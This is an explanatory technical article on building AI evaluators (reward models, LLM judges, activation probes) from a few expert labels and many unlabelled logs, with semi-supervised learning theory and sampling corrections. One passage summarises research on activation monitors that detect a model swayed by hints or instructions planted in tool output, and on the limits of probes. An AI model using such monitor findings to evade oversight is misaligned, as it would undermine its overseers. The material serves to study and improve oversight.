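# What AI evaluators learn to measure from few expert labels and many unlabelled logs

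## Learned evaluators, expert labels and logs

A learned evaluator is a model trained to assign a score or a verdict to an AI system's behaviour, which may be a single answer, a long conversation or a series of actions with software tools. The score may stand for helpfulness, safety, correctness or another quality that no simple program can check. Developers build these evaluators because expert judgement is slow and expensive, and a system in use produces far more behaviour than anyone could read. Experts typically judge a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while the system's logs hold hundreds of thousands more that no expert has seen. Developers often train on both, so what the evaluator measures depends partly on the experts and partly on what the training procedure takes from the logs.

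Suppose a company runs an AI support assistant. Its experts have read 200 transcripts and marked whether the assistant correctly solved the customer's problem in each. Another 200,000 transcripts have no expert label. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) studied a real version of this task in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*. They had models judge conversations from their employer, the contact-centre software vendor Dialpad, in which an AI agent had to resolve a support issue by following a set workflow. A conversation passed if the agent followed the workflow closely, invented no actions, and either resolved the issue, transferred the customer appropriately or rightly recognised the request as out of scope. A proper handover to a human can therefore pass at Dialpad, but the experts in the example would have to decide whether it counts as correctly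 solving the problem.

### What evaluators are for

One use of a learned evaluator is to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer adjusts the model so that its responses earn higher scores from the evaluator. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the evaluator in this role a proxy objective, meaning that it stands in for what people want. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including responses that the evaluator scores too highly by mistake.

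Evaluators also inform release decisions, where a developer needs to know how often a new version fails. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe an evaluator's errors by two rates: the share of true failures that it flags (TPR) and the share of acceptable cases that it flags wrongly (FPR). If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the evaluator reports

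$$\theta \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

Suppose the support company's evaluator flags 80% of unsolved cases and 10% of solved ones, and a new version of the assistant cuts the unsolved share from 30% to 10%. The rate reported by the evaluator falls from 31% to 17%. The 31% is close to the true share only by luck, and the 17% is seven points too high.

The remaining use is monitoring, in which an evaluator scores live traffic and triggers a block, a warning or a human review. Speed and price matter more here than in the other uses because the evaluator runs on every case.

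### Reward models, judges and probes

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to give the preferred response a higher number. Lambert describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state (the list of numbers in which the network represents what it has read) into one score, $r_\theta$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of preference. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

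$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response that people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when the rejected one does. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This is harmless when the developer ranks responses to the same prompt, but it means that raw scores have no natural threshold between "solved" and "not solved". The support company's experts gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than comparisons, so a developer would normally train the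 model to output a probability of "solved" directly.

A judge is a language model that reads the case together with instructions or a scoring guide and returns a verdict. Developers can make one by prompting alone, and can also fine-tune it on expert labels. Judges are quick to set up, but their quality varies greatly with the underlying model. When Laskar and colleagues compared 22 models on the support-agent conversations, average agreement with a stronger reference judge ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reference judge was itself a language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so these figures measure how closely cheaper judges agree with a more expensive one and do not directly measure agreement with experts.

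A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of another model, that is, the hidden states it computes while processing text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. If $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens, the probe computes

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j,$$

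and $\sigma(f+b)$ is the probability that the text belongs to the class of interest. Training sets only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. The monitored model produces its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. The team at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, and its best ones performed comparably to language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

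Some results suggest that a probe can read information a system holds about its own behaviour. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts, before a model has written any code, whether the code will pass its tests. Its AUC was 0.881, meaning that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 88% of the time. Prompt length alone, however, reached 0.657. Length is a competing feature here, a property of the cases that an evaluator can track instead of the intended quality. The experiment guarded against this by removing from the hidden states whatever prompt length explained linearly, but a developer has to think of that precaution in advance.

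In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Monitors that read the original computations did better than those that read activations from a reworded or reformatted replay of the same exchange, but the advantage over the best replay was at most 0.014 AUC. Most of the usable signal survived without the computation that had produced the behaviour, which weakens any claim that a probe is trustworthy simply because it reads a model's internal activations. The result does not make activations worthless, because the monitors were more elaborate than a linear probe and the original computations helped more on cases where rewording changed the model's behaviour.

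### Few labels, many logs

An expert label is a judgement on one case by a person whose judgement the evaluator should reproduce. Unlabelled logs are records of system behaviour, with or without user reactions, that no expert has judged. Expert labels cost much more than logs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) puts expert annotation of one agent's trajectory in healthcare, law or finance at several dollars, and a call to a language-model judge at cents. These figures are a consultancy's rule of thumb, not measurements. Expert annotation is expensive because the expert has to follow the retrieved documents, tool calls and intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to 500 dollars an hour for labelling by expert oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each.

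Non-experts cost less than experts, but their labels are not always a substitute. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers labelled short texts for about £0.41 per example, with three people on each. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes 522 support cases for which an expert auditor set the reference labels. A language-model judge matched the auditor better on almost every measure than ordinary annotators did, even when the annotators took a majority vote over three passes. The judge also worked about 15 times faster. Buying more labels from non-experts may therefore not make up for a shortage of judgements from particular experts.

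Logs, by contrast, accumulate as the system runs. At an illustrative 5 dollars a transcript, the support company's 200 labels cost 1,000 dollars. Labelling the remaining 200,000 transcripts would cost 1 million dollars, and the assistant would produce more transcripts in the meantime.

### Training on both

Semi-supervised learning means training on a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled set together. The idea is much older than language models, and many of its methods come from research on image recognition. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark setting that resembles the support company's position, with 200 labelled medical images in a training set of 36,825. But the labelled set is not always that small. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024)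 applied the approach to reward models, and its smallest labelled starting set for a general-purpose language model held 43,750 comparisons.

Most methods fit one general form. Write $f_\theta$ for the evaluator, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ labelled cases and $\tilde{x}_j$ for the $N$ unlabelled ones. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u\big(f_\theta, \tilde{x}_j\big).$$

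The loss $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the experts. The loss $u$ needs no expert labels. It might penalise an evaluator for changing its verdict when someone rewords a transcript, or for disagreeing with a label that another model predicted. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the logs count relative to the labels, and at $\lambda = 0$ the logs have no effect. In the support case, $n$ is 200 and $N$ is 200,000.

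No expert has looked at the cases in the second sum, so the designer has to assume, through the choice of $u$, what an unlabelled transcript is evidence of. If that assumption is wrong, adding logs only makes the evaluator more confident in its wrong conclusions.

The pretrained language model from which training usually starts is a third influence, and it appears in neither sum. It already represents some properties of text more readily than others. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect by training reward models from two pretrained families, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference data with the same settings. They then used the reward models to rank one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words of individual achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based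 models ranked words of love and relationships higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and that many did not close the gap in an exploratory run with a third family, Qwen.

One-word answers about values differ greatly from support transcripts, so we can't use this experiment to estimate how much pretraining will affect a verdict on a billing problem. But the support company has only 200 labels, about five hundred times fewer than the experiment had. With so few, much of what the labels don't determine will depend on the starting model. A probe depends on that model even more, because training the probe never changes the activations it takes as input.

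### Intended quality, expert labels and target

The intended quality, the expert labels and the target are easy to confuse. The intended quality is what the company cares about, namely whether the customer's problem was correctly solved. The expert labels are judgements of that quality made from a transcript, and they can be wrong. For example, an expert may approve a plausible repair that failed an hour after the chat ended. The target is the quality that the evaluator's scores track after training, whether or not it is the intended one.

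Suppose the experts marked 140 of the 200 transcripts as solved and 60 as unsolved, and that the customer signed off politely in 134 of the solved cases and 6 of the unsolved ones. An evaluator that had learned only to detect polite sign-offs would agree with the experts on 188 transcripts, or 94%. An evaluator that had learned to recognise correct solutions, but made a few mistakes, might also score 94%. The company could tell which one it had built only from the 12 transcripts where the customer was polite about an unsolved problem or didn't sign off politely after a solved one. There could be thousands of such transcripts among 200,000 logs.

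Competing features can lie outside the behaviour being judged. Laskar and colleagues showed judges pairs of responses in both orders. In 45.6% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked whichever response came first both times, so its choices in those pairs followed position.

More labels would help with the courtesy problem, but they do not by themselves determine what the evaluator learns to measure. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry model can represent human preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison. Two teams could therefore collect unlimited, error-free labels from the same people and still train different evaluators because they sampled different responses.

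The target can also stop matching the experts after deployment. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an evaluator was trained or tested on and those it now scores. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, although the task was the same. Drift is a growing gap between the evaluator's scores on the logs and what the experts would have said about them. For the support company, a new product line, an updated assistant or a change in how customers write could cause drift.

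The company could use the 200,000 transcripts for training in several ways, each based on a different assumption about what they mean. It could treat them as negative examples and contrast them with transcripts that experts have approved. It could have a model label them, then train on these pseudo-labels as if experts had written them. It could search them for patterns, such as groups of similar conversations, and use the few expert labels only to interpret those patterns. Or it could read them as a record of user reactions, using a thumbs-up, a complaint or a second call about the same fault in place of an expert's judgment.

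## Deciding whether unlabelled logs can help

All these uses need an assumption because the logs don't include the experts' judgements. If $x$ is a transcript and $y$ is the experts' judgement of it, the 200,000 transcripts are a sample from $p(x)$, the distribution of support conversations. The evaluator has to learn $p(y \mid x)$, the chance that an expert would call a given transcript solved. With enough logs, the company could learn $p(x)$ almost perfectly and still know nothing about $p(y \mid x)$.

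Suppose 30,000 of the transcripts end in a proper handover to a human. Those cases are good only if the experts count a handover as solving the problem, which is still an open question. The transcripts are identical either way, so no analysis of them could reveal the answer, but a handful of labelled handovers would.

Unlabelled cases are useful only to the extent that $p(x)$ carries information about the joint distribution $p(x,y)$, as Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, point out, and this requires an assumption connecting the two. A survey by Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, includes a proof that Seeger gave in 2000. Let one set of parameters, $\mu$, generate the cases and another, $\theta$, generate the labels once the cases exist. If nature picks $\mu$ and $\theta$ independently,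 then

$$p(\theta \mid \text{labelled cases, unlabelled cases}) = p(\theta \mid \text{labelled cases}).$$

More logs improve the estimate of $\mu$, but they don't change the estimate of $\theta$ unless the designer assumes that $\mu$ and $\theta$ depend on each other. Without that assumption, the estimate of $\theta$ depends only on the labels.

### The cluster, low-density and manifold assumptions

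Most of the links that designers assume are versions of the idea that cases close to each other tend to have the same label, with different definitions of "close".

Under the cluster assumption, cases in the same dense group share a label. Suppose many conversations about passwords end with the customer back in the account, while many others repeat without progress until the customer leaves. If these form two groups, and experts would pass nearly everything in the first and fail nearly everything in the second, a few labels are enough to classify thousands of transcripts. The assumption fails if the conversations group by topic instead, because a group of all billing conversations contains both solved and unsolved cases. In some experiments, a competing feature such as topic displaces the quality that the designers wanted.

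The low-density assumption is that the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few cases. If the assistant nearly always either completes a repair or gives up at the first step, the boundary between solved and unsolved would fall among half-finished repairs, which are rare. But if the assistant often offers temporary workarounds, and the experts pass some and fail others, the boundary runs through one of the most crowded regions in the logs.

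The manifold assumption has two versions, and Mey and Loog warn that people confuse them. The weaker version is only that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. Lafferty and Wasserman showed for regression that knowing this surface is not enough to beat a method that uses labels alone. The version that matters for semi-supervised learning adds that cases close together *along the surface* have similar labels. For example, one transcript may cover a router repair in three terse messages and another may cover the same repair in twenty chatty ones. The two look very different, but if the logs contain many transcripts of intermediate length, a label can spread from one to the other through this chain. The label can also spread to transcripts where it is wrong, such as one in which the assistant skips the final step, because their wording is almost the same.

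The pretrained model also affects which transcripts count as close, because it usually produces the numerical representation of each transcript. Two pretrained models can therefore group the same 200,000 transcripts differently.

### When a few labels are enough

Suppose the cluster assumption holds for the support company. The logs fall into two groups, and experts would call 90% of one group solved and 90% of the other unsolved. The company draws five transcripts at random from each group, has experts label them, and gives the whole group the majority verdict. The chance of giving a group the wrong verdict is under 1%. Ten labels would then provide most of the benefit of 200. The evaluator would still be wrong on a tenth of the cases, because the exceptions in each group get the same verdict as the rest.

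Castelli and Cover made this precise. As Sinha and Belkin state their theorem, the cases come from two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, one for each class, and a share $\eta$ belongs to the first class. With $l$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled cases, the error in excess of the best achievable is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{u}\right) + e^{-Dl + o(l)}, \qquad D = -\log\left\{2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx\right\}.$$

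The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 if they never produce the same case to 1 if they are identical. With 70% of cases solved and an overlap of 0.5, $D$ is about 0.78, so each extra label cuts the second term by more than half, while halving the first term takes twice as many logs. This is why labelled cases are called "exponentially more valuable" than unlabelled ones. The comparison assumes that the classes can be found almost entirely from the logs and that labels are needed only to name them, so it is not an argument against using logs.

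Castelli and Cover assumed that $p_1$ and $p_2$ were known, and that only which was which and how common each was remained unknown. But nobody knows the exact distribution of solved support conversations. Ratsaby and Venkatesh relaxed this assumption for one special case, two equally common Gaussian clouds of the same round shape with unknown centres. In that case the first term shrinks only as $d/u^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so halving it takes eight times as many logs. Castelli and Cover's rate also describes a limit in which the number of unlabelled cases grows faster than the cube of the number of labelled ones. The cube of the company's 200 labels is 8 million, and it has only 200,000 transcripts, so it can't use the formula as a forecast.

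Real text can still satisfy the assumption well enough for logs to help. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell trained classifiers on a few labelled documents and many unlabelled ones, using a model that treats a document as a bag of words with no order. This model of language is extremely crude, yet the approach works in some text domains. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, proved for finite samples that semi-supervised learning clearly beats learning from labels alone on large classes of problems. But for any fixed gap between clusters, enough labelled cases make the unlabelled ones unnecessary, though a company with 200 labels may be far from that point.

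### Limits when the link is unknown

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much logs can help a designer who has no idea how labels relate to the structure of the cases. They assumed the learner knows the unlabelled distribution $p(x)$ perfectly, which is the most that logs could provide, and asked how many labels this would save in the worst case. For simple rules on a line, such as "everything above this threshold is good", they proved that knowing a smooth $p(x)$ reduces the number of labels required by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for every class of rules.

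The conjecture was partly right. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proved a modified version for cases where one of the candidate rules is perfectly correct and the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its rules are. The possible saving then has a ceiling that rises with the VC dimension. The conjecture fails for infinitely flexible classes, and the paper constructs a problem that a method with unlabelled data can learn but no method using labels alone can. An evaluator built on a language model can express a vast range of rules, so these ceilings leave room for large savings but give no reason to expect any. Even a factor-of-2 saving would spare the company another 200 labels.

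Dughmi and Pour (2026) use a narrower benchmark in *Relatively Smart II*. Some error guarantees hold only for a particular distribution of cases, and the benchmark includes only those that a developer can confirm from a sample of unlabelled cases. They proved that when one of the candidate rules is perfectly correct, a semi-supervised method can come within a constant factor of every such guarantee without extra labels, provided that it has on the order of $m^2$ unlabelled cases for $m$ labelled ones. For 200 labels, $m^2$ is 40,000. However, a method that can access the candidate rules only by repeatedly finding the one that best fits some labelled sample needs an impractically large number of these searches to save labels on this scale. The logs can therefore contain the necessary information even when no practical general-purpose procedure can extract it.

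All these are worst-case results, which assume nothing about how labels relate to the logs. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the low-density cut can still go wrong when the data come from two single-peaked groups with one label each. With two Gaussians of equal width centred at 0 and 2, the best boundary is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data. With a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, cutting at the emptiest point between them gives an error about a quarter higher than the best boundary does. In a third example the error is double that of the best boundary. A method that used a modest number of labels and ignored the unlabelled data would do better in all three.

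They also proved that a wrong assumption can cause error that more labels can't remove. Suppose a designer discards every rule that doesn't fit the structure of the logs. If the experts' actual rule disagrees with each remaining rule on at least 5% of cases, the evaluator's error is at least 5%, however many labels the company buys.

### Which way the causes run

Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012, in work summarised by Mey and Loog, that whether unlabelled data can help depends on the direction of causation. Their model assumes that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. As a result, $p(x)$ carries no information about $p(y \mid x)$ if the features cause the label, but it can if the label causes the features. In medicine, for instance, a disease causes its symptoms, so unlabelled records of symptoms may help in learning to diagnose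 it, but unlabelled records of risk factors, which cause the disease, should not. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used this distinction to design a method that takes unlabelled data only from the effects.

In the support case, causation runs in both directions. An expert reads the transcript before giving a verdict, so the transcript causes the label. But whether the repair worked affects what the customer writes next, so the intended quality also causes part of the transcript. On this argument, the logs could help an evaluator recognise working repairs by their effects, such as a customer reporting that the connection is back, but could not help it learn how the experts treat handovers. A polite sign-off is also partly an effect of a working repair, but it has other causes, including the customer's manners.

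Logs that carry no information about $p(y \mid x)$ can still be useful, because an evaluator's average error also depends on how common each kind of case is. Suppose 70 of the company's 200 labelled transcripts concern billing, and the experts marked 28 of these and 112 of the other 130 as solved, an overall rate of 70%. Billing makes up 35% of the labelled transcripts but only 30% of the logged conversations. Reweighting the two groups to match the logs gives a better estimate, 72%, without any assumption about clusters.

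Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, worked out when this kind of gain is available. They call a parameter well-specified if, for a fixed relation between cases and labels, it stays the same whatever the distribution of cases, $p(x)$. For example, if the true relation is a straight line, the slope of the best-fitting line is the same whether the cases lie between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. If the true relation is $y = x^2$ and the cases are spread evenly, that slope is 1 over the first range and 3 over the second, so knowing where the cases lie helps to estimate it. Xu and colleagues proved that for a well-specified parameter, even knowing $p(x)$ exactly does not reduce the lowest variance achievable in large samples. An efficient estimator, which already reaches that minimum, therefore gains nothing from logs.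 The class prior, which is the share of all logged cases that experts would call good, normally changes with the mix of cases, so logs can help to estimate it.

This doesn't contradict Castelli and Cover, because Xu and colleagues model $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ separately, which excludes the link between them that a cluster assumption supplies. For parameters that are not well-specified, they also construct a "safe" estimator, which in large samples is at least as precise as the labels-only estimator it starts from. This guarantee covers how precisely a chosen parameter is estimated, not the accuracy of every evaluator trained on logs. Krijthe and Loog proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unseen cases under which the semi-supervised version does worse than the supervised one.

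An evaluator that beats the labels-only version may still do no better than one that ignores the transcripts. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, Yuval and Rosset (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that a basic semi-supervised fit cannot improve noticeably on both the supervised fit and a null model that always predicts the average. For the support company, the null model is an evaluator that answers "solved" every time and agrees with the experts on 70% of the labelled transcripts.

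### When the model of the logs is wrong

A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Every practical evaluator is misspecified to some degree. This is usually tolerable when the evaluator learns only from labels, because more labels still move it towards its best possible settings. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* why unlabelled data can move it away from them.

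They studied generative models, which describe how both cases and labels arise, and fitted them by maximum likelihood. If a random share $\alpha$ of a very large data set has labels, the fitted parameters approach the values that maximise

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x,y \mid \theta)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first term measures how well the model describes cases together with their labels, and the second measures how well it describes the cases alone. If the model is correct, the same $\theta$ maximises both, and logs help by making the estimate less noisy. If the model is misspecified, a different $\theta$ can maximise each term, and $\alpha$ determines the balance between them. For the support company $\alpha$ is about 0.001, so the fitted $\theta$ would be almost entirely determined by how well it describes the variation in support conversations.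 The $\theta$ that describes this variation best may not separate solved from unsolved cases.

Cozman and colleagues found that unlabelled records could either help or hurt a simple classifier trained on the Adult database, a public collection of census records. With 30 labelled records, adding unlabelled ones could lower the error, but with larger labelled sets it raised the error. Biased information can make a decent evaluator worse, but it does little harm to one that is already poor. Whether unlabelled logs help when the company has 200 labels will depend on the task, and the company can find out only by comparing evaluators trained with and without the logs on labelled cases.

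The same problem affects methods that combine several crude signals. Suppose the company has three automatic checks that each guess whether a problem was solved, and no expert labels. Code each guess and the true answer as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $a_i$ be the average product of check $i$ and the truth, so that a check that is right 80% of the time has $a_i = 0.6$. If the checks err independently, the average product of checks $i$ and $j$ is $a_i a_j$. The logs reveal all three such products, written $E_{ij}$, and the company can solve for

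$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}.$$

With three checks that are each right 80% of the time, every $E_{ij}$ is 0.36 and the formula correctly returns 0.6. If checks 1 and 2 share a weakness, for instance because both react to short conversations, $E_{12}$ might rise to 0.8. The formula would then return 0.89, which corresponds to being right about 95% of the time. With more logs, the estimate would only converge on this wrong value.

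*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) analysed this method and found that such hidden dependencies cause a bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes. Estimates of $a_i$ from labelled cases do not have this bias. In a test on real data with equal numbers of cases, the labelled approach reached an F1 score of 71.79 and the unlabelled approach 64.81. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure, where 100 is perfect. A correction that takes the median over many triples of checks raised the unlabelled score to 68.12, closing about half of the gap.

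### Who sets the target

A model with a single parameter shows how much depends on the weighting. Let $t = 1$ stand for an evaluator that follows the experts' judgement and $t = 0$ for one that follows a competing feature, such as polite sign-offs. Suppose each labelled case contributes a loss of $(t-1)^2$ and each unlabelled case a loss of $t^2$, multiplied by a weight $w$ that the developer chooses. The total is

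$$L(t) = 200\,(t-1)^2 + 200{,}000\,w\,t^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } t^* = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,w}.$$

If every case counts equally, $w = 1$ and $t^*$ is about 0.001. The expert labels then have almost no effect on the evaluator, even though the optimisation worked perfectly and every expert label was right. With $w = 0.001$, $t^*$ is 0.5. To raise $t^*$ to 0.9, the developer would have to set $w$ to about 0.0001.

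| Weight on each unlabelled case | Minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 |

In this example, the experts decided only where one of the two losses has its minimum. Whoever chose the unlabelled loss and the weight decided everything else and so set the target, perhaps without noticing, since counting every case equally looks like the neutral default. The target also depends on the number of logs. If the company keeps $w$ at 0.001 while its archive grows to 400,000 transcripts, the minimum of the combined loss moves from 0.5 to 0.33 without anyone changing the training code. Averaging each loss over its own cases, as in the general form with the weight $\lambda$, prevents this. With $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to $w = 0.001$ for the original archive, the minimum stays at 0.5 however large the archive becomes.

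Fox-Roberts and Rosten (2014), in *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning*, also developed a method that gives the two sources equal total weight, for use with generative models. Sun, Cheung and Zhang (2017), in *Towards well-specified semi-supervised model-based classifiers via structural adaptation*, compared this remedy with weighting every case equally on a public set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Equal total weight raised mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1, from 0.221 to 0.262. Changing the model's structure until it fitted better raised the score to 0.347, so the weighting was only part of the problem. Sun and colleagues also warn that reweighting is risky when labels are few, because the labelled term is then noisy itself. Other training losses use the expert labels to estimate the error that the logs introduce and subtract it.

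Real losses don't always conflict as these two do. If the unlabelled loss were also $(t-1)^2$, the minimum would be at 1 for every weight, and the logs would only help. An unlabelled loss can also be the same for a good evaluator and a bad one. A penalty for changing the verdict when someone rewords a transcript is zero both for an evaluator that recognises correct solutions and for one that passes every billing case and fails the rest, so we need the labels to tell them apart. Large networks have millions of parameters and can often minimise both losses at once on the training cases. We therefore can't use this two-loss example to predict how far a real evaluator will move.

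### Questions to answer before using logs

A developer can answer most of the following with the labels already in hand.

- What is an unlabelled transcript supposed to be evidence of? The answer should be a sentence that the experts could dispute, such as "conversations that end in the same way deserve the same verdict". "The model will learn useful structure" is too vague for anyone to dispute.
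- Do the labels agree within the groups that the method will use? If a group contains 20 randomly chosen labelled cases and they split 14 to 6, the same as the whole set, membership of the group probably says little about the verdict. Twenty unanimous labels are encouraging, but they are still compatible with exceptions in up to about 14% of the group at 95% confidence.
- Which parts of the transcript are effects of a solved problem, and what else could cause them?
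- Are the labelled cases a random sample of the logs? Cozman and colleagues assumed so, and the billing correction above needs at least a random sample within each group. If the experts read only escalated conversations, the logs describe a different population.
- Does the company want a better evaluator or a better estimate of how often the assistant succeeds? Logs can improve the estimate under much weaker assumptions.
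- Does the version trained on logs beat both the labels-only version and the constant answer "solved", on expert labels that neither training run used?
- How do the verdicts change with the weight? Sun and colleagues take disagreement between the weighted and unweighted fits as a sign of misspecification. The company can train at several values of $\lambda$, including zero, and list the transcripts on which the verdicts differ. Those transcripts are good candidates for the next expert labels.

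## Choosing which cases experts label, and how

The 200 expert labels are the support company's only judgments of whether the assistant solved the problem. So before training starts, the company has to decide who labels, which transcripts they read, what question they answer, and what form their answers take.

### Who labels, and what they answer

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), lay users who set criteria for a language model's outputs emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone more than technical correctness. Labels from such users could teach the company's evaluator to pass a clear, friendly explanation that recommends the wrong repair.

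Skilled labellers can also read the same instruction differently. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners set criteria for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted outputs free of hashtags, but one meant that a company mentioned only as "#Nike" should not appear at all, while another wanted "Nike" to appear without the symbol. "Correctly solved the customer's problem" is at least as open to interpretation, since labellers might disagree about whether a handover counts as a solution.

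The form of the experts' answers also matters. A yes-or-no verdict is quick and sets a threshold, but it gives a narrow pass and a perfect repair the same label. Grades record that difference if the experts draw the lines between grades in the same places. Comparisons need no such lines, but an expert can prefer one of two failed conversations, so comparisons alone don't show whether the assistant solved either problem. Written reasons take longer but explain the verdict. For example, if a conversation contains a wrong repair and ends without a polite sign-off, the verdict "unsolved" could reflect either the repair or the missing sign-off, but the note "reset the wrong router" refers only to the repair.

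The company could also split the verdict into separate questions, such as whether the assistant found the fault, whether its repair was right and whether it invented any action. Three of the nine practitioners found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. Experts can also judge each step instead of the whole conversation, a choice that arises in robotics too.

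### Random, stratified and uncertainty-based samples

In a random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the labelled set resembles the archive apart from random variation. But the sample may include few or no rare cases. If 1,000 of the 200,000 conversations concern closing an account, a random sample of 200 will contain one of them on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

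A stratified sample fixes the number drawn from each group, such as 40 transcripts from each of five topics. If account closures are one of the groups, they are sure to appear. Stratifying doesn't control the mix of transcripts within each group, however. The company would most like extra transcripts in which the customer was polite about an unsolved problem, but it can't select these in advance because only an expert can tell which problems remain unsolved.

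Uncertainty-based sampling selects the transcripts for which a first version of the evaluator gives predictions near 50%, and experts label those. This avoids using labels on easy cases, but it misses cases where the evaluator's prediction is confident and wrong. In the earlier example, experts passed 134 of the 140 transcripts with a polite sign-off. An evaluator that had learned to detect only courtesy would therefore give every polite transcript about a 96% chance of being solved, and uncertainty-based sampling would never select the polite failures. Choosing transcripts on which two evaluators disagree would also miss these failures if both evaluators rely on courtesy.

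### Estimating overall quality from a chosen sample

Active learning means choosing cases for their value in training, and it produces a set that no longer represents the archive. For example, if the first evaluator is unsure about 40,000 transcripts and the company draws most of its labels from those, they will be overrepresented in the labelled set.

| Group | Transcripts in archive | Labels | Labelled "solved" | Transcripts per label |
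|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator unsure | 40,000 | 140 | 70 | 286 |
| Evaluator sure | 160,000 | 60 | 45 | 2,667 |

Experts marked 115 of the 200 transcripts as solved, or 57.5%. But the unsure group, where 50% were solved, makes up only a fifth of the archive, and 75% of the rest were solved, so the right estimate is $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 75\% = 70\%$. The unadjusted figure is 12.5 percentage points too low because the company deliberately sampled more hard cases. An evaluator's accuracy measured on this sample needs the same correction.

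Researchers have long used such weights, for example in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008). Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a version for drawing cases one at a time from a fixed archive. If the archive holds $N$ cases, the company labels $M$ of them, and the $m$-th draw had probability $q_m$ of picking the case it picked, that case receives the weight

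$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

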